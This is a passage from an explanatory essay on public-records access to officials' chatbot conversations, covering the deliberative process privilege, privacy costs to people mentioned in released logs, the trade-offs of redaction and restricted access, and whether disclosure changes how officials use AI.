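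Public bodies can refuse to release chatbot conversations they have on record. In the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), the lawyer Steve Zansberg reviews the main arguments for withholding them. The US housing department refused to release prompts used in writing policy, citing the deliberative process privilege, which protects internal discussion before a decision. Colorado Springs used a similar argument to withhold its mayor's chats, and also argued that they were work product prepared for an elected official. The Texas transport department, by contrast, released many of its employees' conversations.

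The case for the privilege is that officials need to try out bad ideas without having them made public. This argument applies as much to a prompt as to a note to a colleague. Zansberg replies that people are entitled to know who contributes to public policy, and that prompts help determine what a chatbot contributes. As of September 2026, he had found no published court decision that applied the federal law or a state one to officials' chatbot conversations.

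Courts might reasonably apply the privilege to some parts of a conversation and not others. A mayor's half-formed thoughts about a tax look like the discussion the privilege is meant to protect. The case for protection seems weaker for a paragraph that was copied unchanged into a published policy, or for the chatbot's reply to a request for a definition.

### The cost to the people recorded

The Washington logs contain much that is irrelevant to judging official work. Employees asked for help writing cover letters for other jobs, declining a birthday invitation, and telling a colleague that their work was poor. One asked how to support an employee with ADHD. That employee had no say in what their manager typed, nor did the pensioner whose email to Bellingham about his utility bills was pasted into ChatGPT.

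Records officers redacted confidential personnel information, details of an open police case, and homeless-encampment tracking code that could have exposed the city to attack. But Sanford found that many logs contained sensitive personal information that didn't meet the legal threshold for redaction. KNKX and Cascade PBS chose not to name individual employees, but others who obtain the logs could.

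More people are likely to read these conversations. In Cascade PBS's *Stories on city employees’ AI use in WA leads to impact nationwide*, Sanford describes a Stanford University project to build a repository of government chat logs, with hundreds of records requests planned. The repository would be useful for studying how officials use AI, but it would also make an old remark about a colleague much easier to find.

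There are several ways to reduce these costs, and each removes something a reviewer might need:

| Protection | How it could work | What the reviewer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Limited purpose | The city opens logs only to investigate a specific suspicion | Misconduct that nobody suspects, as in Bellingham |
| Restricted access | An auditor reads everything and the public gets a short account | The chance to check the auditor's conclusions |
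| Redaction | The city blacks out names and confidential details | Any evidence in the hidden passages |
| Relevant part only | The department releases only official conversations, as with Kyle | The means to check what it left out |

*When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends restricting access by showing different people different versions of one record. A full log can expose sensitive data, while a summary can leave out evidence someone needs to challenge a decision, so each version should refer to the same action and source record. Garcia could then see the prompt about her street and the four added words without seeing anyone else's email. An auditor could open the full log if Garcia disputed the account.

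The same approach would improve a release like Kyle's. The department could keep the full export and let the ICO compare it with the seven questions, without publishing his personal chats. The public would still have to trust the ICO, but the ICO has less reason than the department to protect the minister.

### Whether people type differently when others may read it

Officials who expect their chatbot conversations to be released may write more carefully, or stop using the chatbot for anything awkward. The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?* raises this possibility about the release of Kyle's conversations, and notes that ministers' search histories have stayed private. *When Agents Act Unwatched* cites work by Chappidi and colleagues showing that keeping records for accountability can cause worries about surveillance and provoke resistance. Their work makes a change in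 officials' behaviour plausible, but doesn't show how prompts change.

The Washington logs can't show it either, because staff wrote most of them before they knew about the records request. The jokes, job applications and contract prompts suggest that many didn't expect anyone else to read their chats. Some histories end with the user asking how to export them, probably after the request arrived.

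People are sometimes candid even when they expect their chats to be read. Many of Kontorovich and Wallach's students openly asked for solutions in chats they knew their teacher would read, but they had less to lose than an official who might face an investigation.

Bellingham could provide a better test, since it still lets staff use ChatGPT. Researchers could request the logs from the year after Sanford's stories and compare them with the earlier ones. A drop in personal questions would be harmless and probably welcome, but a drop in prompts about favouring a vendor would be harder to interpret, because employees might have stopped the practice or might have logged out before using ChatGPT for it.
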